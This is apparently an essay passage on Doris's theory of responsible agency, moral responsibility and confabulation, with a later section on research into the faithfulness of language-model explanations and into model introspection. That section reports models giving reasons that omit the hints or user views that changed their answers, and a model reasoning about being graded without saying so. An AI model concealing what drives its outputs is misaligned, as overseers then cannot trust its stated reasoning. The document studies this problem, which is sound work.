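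Doris thinks the explanations people exchange in this way need to be acceptable to the listener more than they need to be accurate. So the woman's brother has to look at more than what she says to know whether she really cares about teaching.

### Recognizing a value over time

Doris therefore looks for a pattern in what someone thinks, how she justifies herself and what she does. If a value explains the pattern best, other people may conclude that she holds it and that the conduct is her own. Doris compares this to a doctor taking a patient's history or keeping the patient overnight for observation. The evidence should cover many occasions and support conclusions about the person's state of mind.

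A made-up example shows why time helps. Suppose half the people in an office value honesty and admit costly mistakes 90% of the time. The others admit them 50% of the time, perhaps because they are in a good mood or someone is watching. If Maya admits one mistake, the chance that she values honesty rises from 50% to 64%. If she admits nine out of ten, it rises to about 98%.

Doris hopes this answers the skeptic. A defeater could easily explain one admission, but it would take an extraordinary series of coincidences to produce nine. He claims only that people can be confident enough to praise or blame Maya, not that the evidence is conclusive.

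But the calculation assumes that the other influences vary between occasions. If the same supervisor was standing behind Maya every time, we learn little more from nine admissions than from one. Matthew Taylor (2018), in *Agency enhancement and social psychology*, imagines Amy, who values helping others. She doesn't help when bystanders do nothing or when the person in need belongs to a certain race, but she does help after someone has subtly copied her posture. Watching Amy for longer wouldn't rule out defeaters, because they may be producing the pattern. We would need to see what she does when they are absent or push her the other way.

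Maya's record is also better evidence that she values honesty than that this value led her to make any particular admission, and the skeptic asked about particular acts. In this example, even people who don't value honesty admit half of their mistakes, so she might have admitted some of hers anyway.

### Judging a single act

Hirstein and Sifferd object that most judgments of responsibility concern a single act, and that Doris's theory often can't support such judgments. A criminal court has to decide what a defendant intended on one occasion. The US federal rules of evidence even forbid using a person's other crimes to show that he acted in character. If Doris needs a long history of the person's behavior, courts are punishing people whose responsibility nobody has established. If he doesn't, it is unclear why he asks for extended observation.

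Maibom (2018), in *Acting without knowledge*, argues that one drunk drive isn't enough to show that a driver values drinking above other people's safety, so the theory seems to excuse first offenders. She also imagines shooting a squirrel that has ruined her strawberries, although she supports wildlife charities and cries when she sees a dead squirrel on the road. The shooting doesn't fit her values, but surely she is responsible for it.

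Doris concedes that the conditions for confidently attributing agency may be met less often than one might wish, but he also allows for other forms of agency. This leaves open whether the drunk driver is responsible.

A better reply is that a single crime can contain a pattern. A man who spends a week buying poison, looking up the dose and arranging an alibi reveals a good deal about his priorities. Hechler and Kessler (2018), in *Talking to others*, also suggest that people need to see many good deeds to credit someone with a good value, while one sufficiently extreme misdeed may reveal a bad one. These points help with planned or terrible acts, but not with the squirrel example.

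A person's values don't help explain responsibility for lapses either. About 37 children a year have died of heatstroke in the United States since 1998 after their parents forgot them in hot cars, according to figures that Samuel Murray (2018) cites in *Why value values?* A father who does this may love his child more than anything, so his forgetting doesn't express his values. Doris is inclined not to hold people responsible for such slips. Murray replies that people do hold one another responsible for forgetting things, such as anniversaries. He thinks that if the father is responsible, it is because the father failed to be vigilant when he could and should have been.

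In *Negotiating responsibility*, Sommers (2018) thinks philosophers shouldn't try to settle such cases. He discusses the film *Manchester by the Sea*, in which a man named Lee goes out for beer after drinking all evening and forgets to put the screen in front of the fireplace. His three children die in the fire that follows, and he is appalled when the police don't charge him. Sommers argues that since Doris treats agency as a negotiation, Doris should let Lee, his wife and their neighbors negotiate Lee's responsibility too. No theory would console Lee. But a town can agree to blame someone who did nothing wrong, and that person would need a standard that doesn't depend on the town's agreement.

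### When the conversation goes wrong

In *Manipulation, oppression, and the deep self* (2018), Vargas considers cases in which other people have instilled a person's values. One is Patty Hearst, who was kidnapped by a militant group in 1974 and then took part in its activities. According to Vargas, Doris thinks indoctrination probably damages a person's ability to value things or to express what she values. On this view, Hearst was responsible if she acted on her values without such impairment, but not if indoctrination had damaged either ability.

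Vargas answers that manipulation could be much narrower. Someone could secretly remove a professor's generosity toward students, but only in workshops, and leave the rest of his mind alone. Oppression can have similar effects in real life. A woman whose partner abuses her may come to believe that she deserves it, and a worker may accept low pay because he has absorbed other people's contempt for his race or class. If they plan around these beliefs and defend them, they seem to be acting on their values. Doris could require values to have the right history, but he has deliberately based agency on a person's present psychology.

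Doris says that responsible agency requires a relationship of mutual influence, which rules out some of the worst cases, such as a kidnapper who reshapes his captive's opinions while she has hardly any power over his. But people can also lead one another astray. Lambert and Dennett point to Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which many participants followed instructions to give another person what they believed were painful shocks. The experimenter and the participant were cooperating to advance science and had a kind of "positive alliance," much like a therapist and client.

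In *The tangled web of agency*, Pe-Curto, Deonna and Sander (2018) describe the problem of bad company. Someone whose judgment depends heavily on the people around her is badly placed to judge those people, and she may need some of the independent reflection that Doris plays down. In *The dark side of dialog*, Couchman, Birster and Coutinho (2018) recommend that people learn to monitor their own thinking. They cite a study in which students rated their confidence in each answer during an exam. These ratings were a better guide than first instincts when the students were deciding whether to change an answer.

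An exam has correct answers, though, so students can find out whether their confidence was justified. A woman who wonders whether she deserves her partner's treatment can't check her answer that way. She may do better by talking to her sister, or to anyone else whose opinion doesn't depend on his. This is still conversation, but she has to notice that what she hears conflicts with her partner's account and think about which to believe.

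### Legal liability

Mattei (2018), in *Talking to others' selves*, argues that the theory fits American law badly. In *Brown v. Kendall* (1850), a man used a stick to break up a fight between his dog and another, and accidentally hit the other dog's owner in the eye. The court ruled that he was liable only if he had failed to take ordinary care, which could be decided without knowing what he valued. Courts also hold employers liable for harm that their employees cause at work, whatever the employers value.

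The rule about employers is a weak objection to a theory of moral responsibility. When a delivery company pays for an accident, the victim gets compensation, and nobody has to think the owner deserves resentment. Negligence is a better example for Mattei, because people do blame one another for carelessness. Doris can explain why a man who never bothers to look behind him deserves blame, since the habit suggests how little he cares about others, but has less to say about a careful man's one mistake.

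Mattei also notes that criminal liability doesn't usually depend on whether offenders understand their own motives. A man who kills his business partner on purpose is guilty even if he wrongly believes he did it for his family's sake. On this point, the law is consistent with Doris's rejection of the accuracy condition.

### Working on the defeaters

Dunning (2018), in *Moral agency among the ruins*, suggests that other people may influence what we do mostly through defeaters, and less through our moral reasoning. People usually predict that they would confront someone who made a racist or sexist comment, but when it happens, they tend to ignore the comment or change the subject. Dunning thinks the politeness they have spent their lives learning defeats their values. They could discuss equality for years and still say nothing when someone makes such a comment. A workplace that wants its staff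 to object to these comments might have to change what counts as rude.

Matthew Taylor describes two ways of making people more resistant to defeaters. In a 1988 study, participants heard an actor playing a maintenance worker fall from a ladder in the next room. Nursing students were less likely to help when other people did nothing, but registered nurses helped as often as when they were alone. Taylor credits the nurses' training and experience, although they may differ from students in other ways. In a later study, people had to decide quickly whether to shoot figures on a screen. Those who had adopted the plan "If I see a person, then I will ignore his race!" shot fewer unarmed people.

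This proposal fits Doris's theory well, since he thinks people often need help to act on their values. But he warns that circumstances can upset such plans. The plans also work only against influences that someone has identified, and they may protect a group without protecting each person in it. An election office can rotate the order of candidates' names so that no candidate benefits overall, but an undecided voter is still just as likely to be swayed by whichever name comes first.

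### Three views of people who misdescribe their motives

Neil Levy and Angela Smith disagree with Doris about what responsibility requires when people are wrong about themselves. In *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2014), Levy argues that a person is responsible for an act only if she is aware of the facts that give it its moral significance. She needn't be thinking about these facts at the time, but they must be readily available to her and able to guide what she does. Levy's condition is less demanding than the accuracy condition, because it requires her to know her motive only when it makes a moral difference.

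In *Responsibility for Attitudes* (2005), Smith holds that people are responsible for attitudes that reflect their judgments about what matters, even if they never chose or noticed those attitudes. Someone who forgets a close friend's birthday didn't decide to forget, but the friend may reasonably feel hurt, because people tend to remember what they care about. On Smith's view, people are responsible for any attitude they can sensibly be asked to justify. They may have a good justification, so being responsible doesn't always mean being to blame.

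The table applies the three views to Carl, to Doris's voter, and to Helen, the manager who rejected a woman for lack of experience but would have hired a man with the same record.

| | Doris | Levy | Angela Smith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carl, who is cruel but believes he is honest | Responsible if hurting his friend is something he values | Responsible for a remark he knew would hurt, but not for a malice he is unaware of | Responsible if the remark reflects how little he thinks her feelings count |
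| Helen, the biased manager | Not responsible for the bias if she would reject it as a reason | Responsible for rejecting the applicant, but not for discriminating | Responsible if the bias reflects a judgment about women |
| The voter swayed by ballot order | Responsible for being willing to support him, but not for choosing him over his rival | Responsible if she knows what he stands for | Responsible for judging him acceptable |

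Smith's view seems to fit Carl's case best. His friend objects to how he regards her, and his failure to notice that attitude doesn't make it any better. Levy's view still lets us blame him for knowingly humiliating her, but this leaves out part of what she resents. But to know what Carl thinks of her, she has to rely on the kind of evidence Doris recommends, such as whether he is ever this honest with people he likes.

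Helen's case is more difficult. On Doris's theory, the more sincerely she rejects her bias, the less responsible she is for acting on it. It is at least fair to distinguish her from a manager who thinks women belong at home. On Smith's view, her responsibility depends on what the bias is. If Helen gives experience more weight when a man has it, she is making a judgment about qualifications, and the applicant can ask her to defend it. If the bias is only an association that persists despite everything she thinks, it is hard to see what judgment it reflects.

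Levy's requirement excuses Helen for discriminating, since she doesn't know that the applicant's sex made the difference. But she did know that she had an implicit preference for men, and she could have decided what the job required before she read the applications. People can blame her for not doing so without first establishing what caused her decision. The applicant can also ask for a new decision, whether or not Helen is to blame for the old one.

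The three views nearly agree about the voter. On all three, her neighbors may blame her for supporting her candidate if she knew that he had promised to persecute a minority. In *Agency is realized by subpersonal mechanisms too*, Levy goes further and denies that ballot order bypasses agency. It mostly affects people who know little about the candidates or hardly care which one wins. If a well-informed voter is indifferent, either vote expresses her values equally well. If a voter knows too little to express her values by voting, ballot order isn't the main reason her vote fails to express them. This is convincing for indifferent voters, but a voter who slightly prefers the rival does lose something if ballot order tips her the other way.

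### Blame for the explanation itself

Hirstein and Sifferd think we are also responsible for mistaken impressions of our motives when we can correct them. They compare us to a color-blind driver, who can't tell traffic lights apart by color but can memorize their positions. By this standard, the voter isn't to blame for citing the candidate's promise if she has never heard that ballot order can influence votes. Helen has less of an excuse, because she had a reason to doubt her explanation and could have compared the applicant's record with those of the men she had hired.

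Her explanation can also do harm. If Helen tells the applicant that she needs more experience, the applicant may spend two years getting it and be rejected again. Helen might have discriminated without knowing it, but she spoke with more confidence than she had a right to, and the applicant relied on her.

Doris partly excuses people who explain themselves wrongly, because other people expect them to have reasons for what they do and saying nothing can be awkward. The excuse is good for a shopper whom an interviewer stops to ask about stockings, but poor for a manager who has time to check their explanation.

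Carl's explanation makes his remark worse. By saying that he was only being honest, he implies that his friend is at fault for minding the truth. He may not have known better the first time. But if several people have since told him that he is honest in this way only with her, and he repeats the excuse without considering what they said, he is to blame for the excuse too.

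## Language models whose stated reasons leave out the causes

Helen told the applicant that she lacked experience, but didn't mention that the applicant's sex had actually decided the matter. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can also give explanations that leave out the real cause. These omissions are easier to find in a model than in a manager, because researchers can give a model the same application twice, changing only the name, whereas Helen would remember her first decision.

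### How a model produces an answer and a reason

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes how it produces each one. The text so far determines the model's internal state, which determines a score for every possible next token. A rule then selects either the highest-scoring token or a random one, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be drawn. The selected token is added to the text, and the process repeats.

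Many models write a passage of reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, and write an explanation afterwards if the user asks why. The same process produces the reasoning, the answer and the explanation. The reasoning can affect the answer, because it is part of the text from which the model computes the answer, but a later explanation can't. Neither has to describe the calculations that produced the answer, and a model can learn to write convincing reasons without learning to describe those calculations.

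In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that models have no access to the process behind their outputs. This is probably too strong, since some experiments have found models reporting accurately on themselves. It is safer to conclude that a good explanation isn't evidence of such access. Researchers call an explanation plausible if it seems right to people, and faithful to the degree that it matches the factors that produced the output.

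### Changing one factor

In the usual test of faithfulness, researchers change one factor in the prompt, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the explanation mentions the factor. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A model reads that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and has to choose whether Jordan wanted to be helpful or to take credit. It chooses "to be helpful." When the researchers add that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, the model chooses "to take credit." An explanation that mentions the secrecy is faithful in this respect, while one that mentions only that people like recognition at work leaves out what changed the answer.

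Suppose researchers do this with 100 questions and get these results:

| | Explanation mentions the inserted word | Explanation doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changed | 30 | 10 |
| Answer stayed the same | 10 | 50 |

The explanations mention the inserted word in 30 (75%) of the 40 cases where it changed the answer. Many studies report only this rate, but a model could reach 100% by mentioning every inserted word, including those that had no effect. Cheah and colleagues therefore use the correlation between whether a word changes the answer and whether the explanation mentions it. The correlation here is 0.58, and it would be zero for a model that mentioned every word.

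Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that models can be very sensitive to trivial changes. Removing a comma can alter an answer, and the same prompt can produce different answers when repeated. So one changed answer proves little unless the model answers consistently when the prompt stays the same. Like Morris and colleagues' study of people choosing homes, the test can detect only the influences that researchers thought to include.

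### How often models leave out a hint

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) introduced this way of testing chains of thought. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, such as a pattern in the answers' positions or a suggestion from a supposed authority. These features influenced the models' answers but didn't appear in their reasoning, much as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers never mentioned the stockings' position.

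In 2025, Chen and colleagues put six kinds of hints into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young tested the same kinds of hints on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions. Their acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. They least often acknowledged hints that presented an option as their own earlier answer (35.5%) or gave the user's opinion (53.9%).

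A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning passages but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognize the hint and suppress it, but final answers are also usually shorter and leave out much else. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, because in separate work Young found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

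Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested 15 models, including several newer and much larger ones, on questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Each prompt contained evidence of the user's views, either as a plain summary or as raw material such as emails, which was included in the user's message or returned by a software tool. The researchers counted only cases in which the model took no firm position without this evidence. When the model sided with the user after seeing it, they checked whether the model had stated in its reasoning that it would tailor the answer to the user.

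All 15 models stated such a decision less often when the evidence came through a tool than when it came from the user, by between 8 and 77 percentage points. They also stated it less often when they had to infer the user's views. The evidence was worded the same whether it came from the user or the tool, so a difference in content can't explain the first result. Instructing the models to say how each source had shaped their answers narrowed the gap between user and tool for seven models and widened it for four. For some of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because they became less open about evidence in the user's message.

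Less is known about the strongest commercial models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, did report in June 2026 that its model Mythos 5 reasoned at significant rates about being graded and didn't always put this reasoning into words.

### Supplying what was missing

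A stated reason might also make no difference to the choice. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) tested this by supplying the fact that a model had said was missing. For example, asked which film's director died later, a small model rejected *The Hole in the Wall*, saying that its profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence about the death, the model switched to that film. An irrelevant sentence of similar length had no effect, so in this case the reason seems to have mattered.

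Among three small models choosing between four options, the missing fact changed choices more often than an irrelevant sentence did, but Rastogi found no clear difference with three other models, or when the first three had six options. In about 32% of specific complaints, the profile already contained the fact the model called missing. Those reasons resemble Roberto's claim about the brightest stockings, because anyone could refute them by looking at the options.

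### Adding 36 and 59

Tests like these examine only a model's inputs and outputs, but researchers can also study its internal computation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One path through the model estimated the sum roughly while another worked out its last digit, and the two combined to give 95. (If a sum lies between 88 and 97 and ends in 5, it must be 95.) When the researchers asked how it had found the answer, the model described the method taught in school of carrying the 1.

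Anthropic suggests that the model may have learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, while it had to develop its own way of calculating. The question was also ambiguous, like the one that Bortolotti's Swati took as a request for a justification. Carrying the 1 is a good way to show that 36 and 59 make 95, but the model didn't reach its answer that way.

Another of Anthropic's examples is harder to explain this way. When the model was asked for the cosine of a large number, its response sometimes reported a calculation that the researchers found no sign of. When it was given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hinted answer to find steps that would lead to it.

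*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the source of these examples, reports that its method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and even then captured a small fraction of what the model did. The addition case is therefore stronger evidence than the cosine case, because the researchers found a different process at work from the one the model described. In the cosine case they only failed to find the process the model described, and the method could have missed it.

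### Accepting a choice it didn't make

Companies often pay people to compare pairs of responses from a model, then train the model to produce the kind people prefer. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the choice blindness trick on 50 people doing this task. Four times per person, the page asking for their reasons showed the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They missed 91% of the 200 swaps. One person chose a response that traced Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus, then, after the swap, praised the accuracy of the other response, which described Lucifer as a planet.

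As in earlier experiments, a swap counted as missed if the participant didn't object to it. Nine people who never objected could later describe the trick, so Wu's figure probably includes some swaps that people noticed without saying so.

Wu then ran a similar test on 15 models. Each model chose between two responses and gave its reasons. The next message calmly stated that the model had chosen the other response and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted the false attribution at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4.1% to 33% of the time. But each model's original choice and reasons were still in the text, so a model could detect the error without remembering anything.

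When the first answer contained only a choice and no reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Three other models also became significantly more likely to accept the attribution, while six still rejected it almost every time. Wu concludes that some models were only comparing the attribution with their earlier wording, while others went back to the responses themselves.

Models may also accept a false attribution out of deference. When the message named the right choice but pressed the model to change its answer, the typical model did so about 91% of the time. Newer models have replaced all 15 tested, so these percentages describe an earlier generation.

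### A secret choice that was never made

Shkolnikov tested two newer models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, on a case where there may be no original choice to misreport. Shkolnikov gave each model ten numbered options and told it to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE." When later told to reveal its choice, the model named an option.

Every run of the game contained identical text up to that last question, so the model was in the same state each time. Yet its answers were spread across the ten options. If one run ended with option 3 and another with option 7, the difference arose only when the selection rule drew a token at random for the final answer.

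The models could keep a secret choice if they had one. When the text stated that their choice was option 8, they assigned that option about 99.9% probability. When a random draw had already put a choice into the text, they stuck with it about 99% of the time. If Shkolnikov had supplied both a choice and a reason in advance, the models later gave that reason. Otherwise, their reasons fitted whichever option the draw had produced.

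In the card trick, Karin had chosen the blonde woman before the experimenter handed her the wrong photograph. A model that explains its secret choice may not have made any choice before explaining it. But a model that writes "I'll take 7" in its reasoning has put a choice into the text, and it can report that choice later if the reasoning is still there.

### Training models to mention the cause

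Cheah and colleagues tried to train two small models to give more faithful explanations. They rewarded a model when its explanation mentioned an inserted factor that had changed its answer, and when it left out one that hadn't. The correlation between a factor's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation rose from near zero to as high as 0.664, and reached 0.691 on a kind of question not included in training.

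Another kind of training taught the models to predict whether a factor had changed their answers, but they still struggled to mention it when they explained those answers. So a model may be able to identify an influence without disclosing it. The improvements also carried over poorly to other influences. Training on random words made one of the two models slightly better at disclosing the effect of a user's opinion, but didn't help the other. Training on users' opinions didn't help either model disclose the effect of random words.

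People rarely get feedback of this kind, since nobody can show Helen how she would have judged the same application from a man.

### How far the comparison with people goes

Researchers can identify hidden causes in both people and models, but they can show that a cause changed a particular answer only in a model. Ballot order influences some voters, but nobody can tell which ones. If a model answers a prompt consistently, and inserting the word "secretly" changes its answer, the word caused that change.

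The hidden cause isn't always a defeater, though. An expert's suggestion is often a good reason to change an answer, just as the snow scene was a good reason for P.S. to point to a shovel. A model that follows such a suggestion without mentioning it has given an unfaithful explanation, but it may have responded to a good reason. The model is more like Doris's voter when the influence is irrelevant to the question, such as a pattern in the positions of earlier answers.

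It is harder to tell whether models' explanations come from the same source as people's. Nisbett and Wilson think people explain their choices by applying theories, often from their culture, about what usually causes such choices. A model's training text contains many of these theories, and the model's reports can follow them closely.

In Szeider's *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), four models worked on an impossible task and rated their own distress from 1 to 7. The description of one of their tools said it would reset them to a neutral state, though the tool did nothing for the task. After they used it, their ratings fell by 1.17 points on average, as someone who believed the description would expect. Szeider allows that the description may have changed some internal state that the ratings tracked correctly. Either way, the experiment shows that models give the reports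 a theory would lead one to expect, but not that they infer those reports from a theory, as people supposedly do.

Models are at least as fluent as people. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models learned that they had misjudged which answers came from a teenager and had to explain their reasoning. DeepSeek V4 referred to stereotypes in 68 of 114 explanations, far more often than any other model. Yet it had been the least accurate and most confident model when judging the answers without knowing who wrote them. It had no memory between sessions, so it couldn't have learned from its explanations, but its ability to describe the bias was no sign that it was less biased.

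The similarity in fluency between language models and people who confabulate may be only behavioral. P.S. and Roberto apparently believed what they said, but none of these experiments shows that a model believes its explanation or feels sure of it. "Confabulation" is a fair name for the pattern in the text, though whether a model is ever sincere in the way the word implies is an open question.

In most of the human experiments, people such as shoppers explain their choices only afterwards. A model's chain of thought comes before its answer, but it can still leave out a hint that changes the answer. A voter's notes on her deliberations in the booth would have the same gap if the order of the names affected her vote and she never mentioned it. But her notes would record only some of her thinking, and a chain of thought likewise records only some of what a model computes.

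## Accurate self-reports in language models and what they imply for agency

A chain of thought that leaves out some causes can still be right about the ones it mentions. In several experiments, language models have described their own decisions accurately. These results are relevant to some of what theories of agency would require of an agent, but they don't settle whether a model is one.

### Reporting weights that nobody had stated

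In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) adapted the attribute weights that Morris and colleagues used to study people choosing homes. They invented 100 characters, each making one kind of decision, such as Macbeth choosing a condo. For each decision they drew random weights for five attributes, so Macbeth might love natural light and prefer low ceilings. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character without stating the weights. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The table shows how well the models' reports correlated with the weights that best predicted their choices.

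| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Trained characters: guesses by the original, untrained model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Trained characters: after training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Trained characters: after further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New characters: before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| New characters: after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The further training gave the models the correct weights for half of the characters, and the researchers tested the models on the other half. The improvement carried over to new characters, for whom the models used whatever weights they already had. The trained models came close to the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found in one of their studies of people.

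Nisbett and Wilson thought that people's accurate reports come from shared theories that happen to fit. That can't explain these results, because no shared theory implies that Macbeth likes low ceilings, and the models could hardly guess the weights before training. The trained models also couldn't have worked out the weights by rereading their choices, since those choices were in other conversations.

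But Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Training on the choices may have separately taught them to choose by certain weights and to describe those weights. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* calls this problem "causal bypassing". It occurs when an experimenter changes a model's internal state and the model's report changes to match, but the report doesn't depend on the state. Similarly, a man whose parents taught him both to be cautious and to call himself cautious might still call himself cautious after he had become reckless.

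### Explanations that help others predict

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested ordinary explanations by asking whether they help an observer predict what a model will do next. In one task, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A second model sees the answer and predicts what the first will say about a similar patient, once with the explanation and once without it. The measure, called normalized simulatability gain, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

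gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% of the time with it, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. A useless explanation has a gain of zero, and a misleading one has a negative gain.

Across 7,000 pairs of questions, the 18 models' gains ranged from 11% to 36.5%. The models' explanations of their own answers also helped more than other models' explanations of the same answers, even when the other models were stronger. This comparison matters because Nisbett and Bellows's observers did about as well as the participants. The blog post *LLM introspection research is missing Nisbett and Wilson's* argues that researchers studying introspection in models have mostly dropped this control.

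The models' advantage over outsiders in predicting their own behavior is some evidence of self-knowledge. However, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes research suggesting that models predict one another better the more alike they are. Since a model is most like itself, similarity may explain the advantage.

About 6% to 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors that Mayne and colleagues used. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let a car continue straight and kill four men, or make it swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve.

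### Planting a concept

Lindsey looked for self-knowledge by directly changing a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that make up its internal state. Researchers can find a pattern that represents bread by comparing a model's activations on prompts about bread with its activations on prompts about other topics. In concept injection, they add this pattern to the model's activations while it is doing something unrelated.

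Lindsey told models that someone might inject a "thought" and asked whether they detected one. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time, before writing anything that could have given the concept away. It reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. It also made some odd mistakes, such as denying that it detected anything after an injection of "ocean" and then adding, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

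Lindsey counts a report as introspective only if it meets four criteria.

| Criterion | What it requires | A report that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The report is true | A model claims knowledge it lacks |
| Grounding | The report would change if the state changed | A model calls itself a transformer only because training taught it to |
| Internality | The report doesn't rely on reading the model's own output | A model notices from its last few sentences that it keeps mentioning bread |
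| Metacognitive representation | The model registers the state before putting it into words | An injection of "love" makes a model complete "I am thinking about" with "love" |

Lindsey has only indirect evidence for the last criterion. A model can name a concept just because the injection makes the word more likely, but to say that it detects an injection, it apparently has to register that something is unusual. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) proposes a looser, "lightweight" conception, on which an accurate report is introspective if the right kind of causal process links it to the state it describes. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) instead requires a model to have better access to its own states than an outsider.

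Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the card trick. The model read a sentence and had to say what word came to mind, but Lindsey filled in its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread." When asked whether it had meant to say this, the model usually said it was an accident. When Lindsey injected the pattern for bread before the inserted answer, the model was more likely to accept the word as intended, and it made up a reason for thinking of it. Injecting the pattern after the answer didn't have this effect. The model therefore seems to check its answer against a trace of what it was about to say, and Lindsey's injection falsified that trace. In the card trick, by contrast, people accepted the wrong photograph although nobody had tampered with their memory of choosing.

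### Detecting a disturbance without its content

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the injection experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. The models often reported an injected thought but named the wrong one. Qwen, one of the two models, made 4,733 wrong guesses, of which 74.8% were "apple." If the model had partly identified the injected concept, its wrong guesses should have been related to it. When the injection stopped before the model began to reply, Qwen detected it about as often but mentioned the concept much less. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that models can detect that something has happened without identifying what, and then confabulate the content. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of confabulation in people.

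In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that a smaller Qwen model had some knowledge of which concept had been injected. They stopped the injection before asking about it, and the model could often pick the concept from a list of nine, although it never picked cats or bread. Lederman and Mahowald object that an earlier injection may make a concept more likely to come up without the model recognizing it as injected.

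Detection depended heavily on the prompt. In the study by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, the average probability of a correct "yes" rose from 0.3% to 39.9% when the prompt included a document explaining how introspection might work. The same document made a Llama model less accurate.

Two studies have traced how injecting a concept into a model leads to a report. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) identifies one set of components that responds to disturbances and another that produces the answer "no" by default. When the first set is active enough, it suppresses the second. Naming the concept depends on largely separate processes in later layers. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a concept at one of ten places in a text and asked three models where it was. The models were right between 44% and 66% of the time on average,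 compared with 10% for guessing, though the researchers had selected concepts that the models located well. Some components affected whether a model reported a change, and others affected which place it named.

The worry about causal bypassing applies here too. A commenter on the post about it imagines a playwright who has bet $1,000 that he can work "aardvark" into a play about brain stimulation. He has a patient tell the surgeon that he sees something, because that lets the patient mention an aardvark. An injected concept might likewise push a model to say "yes" because that lets it discuss the concept. But when Lindsey told the model it could talk about any concept if it detected nothing, it still succeeded 18% of the time. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that detection also survived a prompt that penalized naming any concept. These results make it unlikely that the model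 says "yes" just to discuss the concept.

It is harder to show that the reports are specifically about the model itself. The philosophical paper *Introspection in LLMs* argues that models base their self-reports on information that could equally support judgments about another system. Some of Lederman and Mahowald's results fit this objection. At many of the injection layers they tested, Qwen was as likely to report an injected thought in another model as in itself. At other layers it did distinguish the two, but at one of these it also reported, 29% of the time, feeling as though it had hands.

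### Accuracy without reflection

Doris's theory and most of the replies to it are about people, so applying them to models requires some inference. The accuracy condition would require a model to be right about what moved it to act. Detecting an injected thought about bread doesn't show that a model meets this condition, since the thought need not have moved it to do anything. Plunkett and colleagues' study is more relevant, because the weights the models reported did shape the models' choices.

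As with people, it hardly matters whether the model's knowledge comes from introspection. However, causal bypassing, where a report doesn't depend on the weights it describes, would still be a problem, because such a report could be true only by luck. A shopper who confabulates that a nightgown's softness explains the choice, and happens to be right, is lucky in the same way. Lindsey's grounding criterion rules out this kind of luck.

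The condition also concerns the reflection that guides a choice. Plunkett and colleagues had their models answer only "A" or "B" when choosing, and asked about the weights in separate prompts. The models could therefore be accurate about their choices without having reflected on them.

A model's chain of thought can guide its choice. If, before answering, the model writes that ceiling height matters most, writing this may help make it true. A shopper's later explanation can't guide the choice in this way because it comes afterward.

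Some philosophers would ask for more than accurate self-reports. Rousse, in *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, draws on Kant to describe reflective self-consciousness as a unified standpoint from which a subject takes a stand on how things are, evaluates that stand and revises it in light of reasons. Models learn to explain themselves from text in which people do this, so they can produce the language of reflection whether or not they have such a standpoint. None of these experiments tests whether they have one.

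### The capacity to respond to reasons

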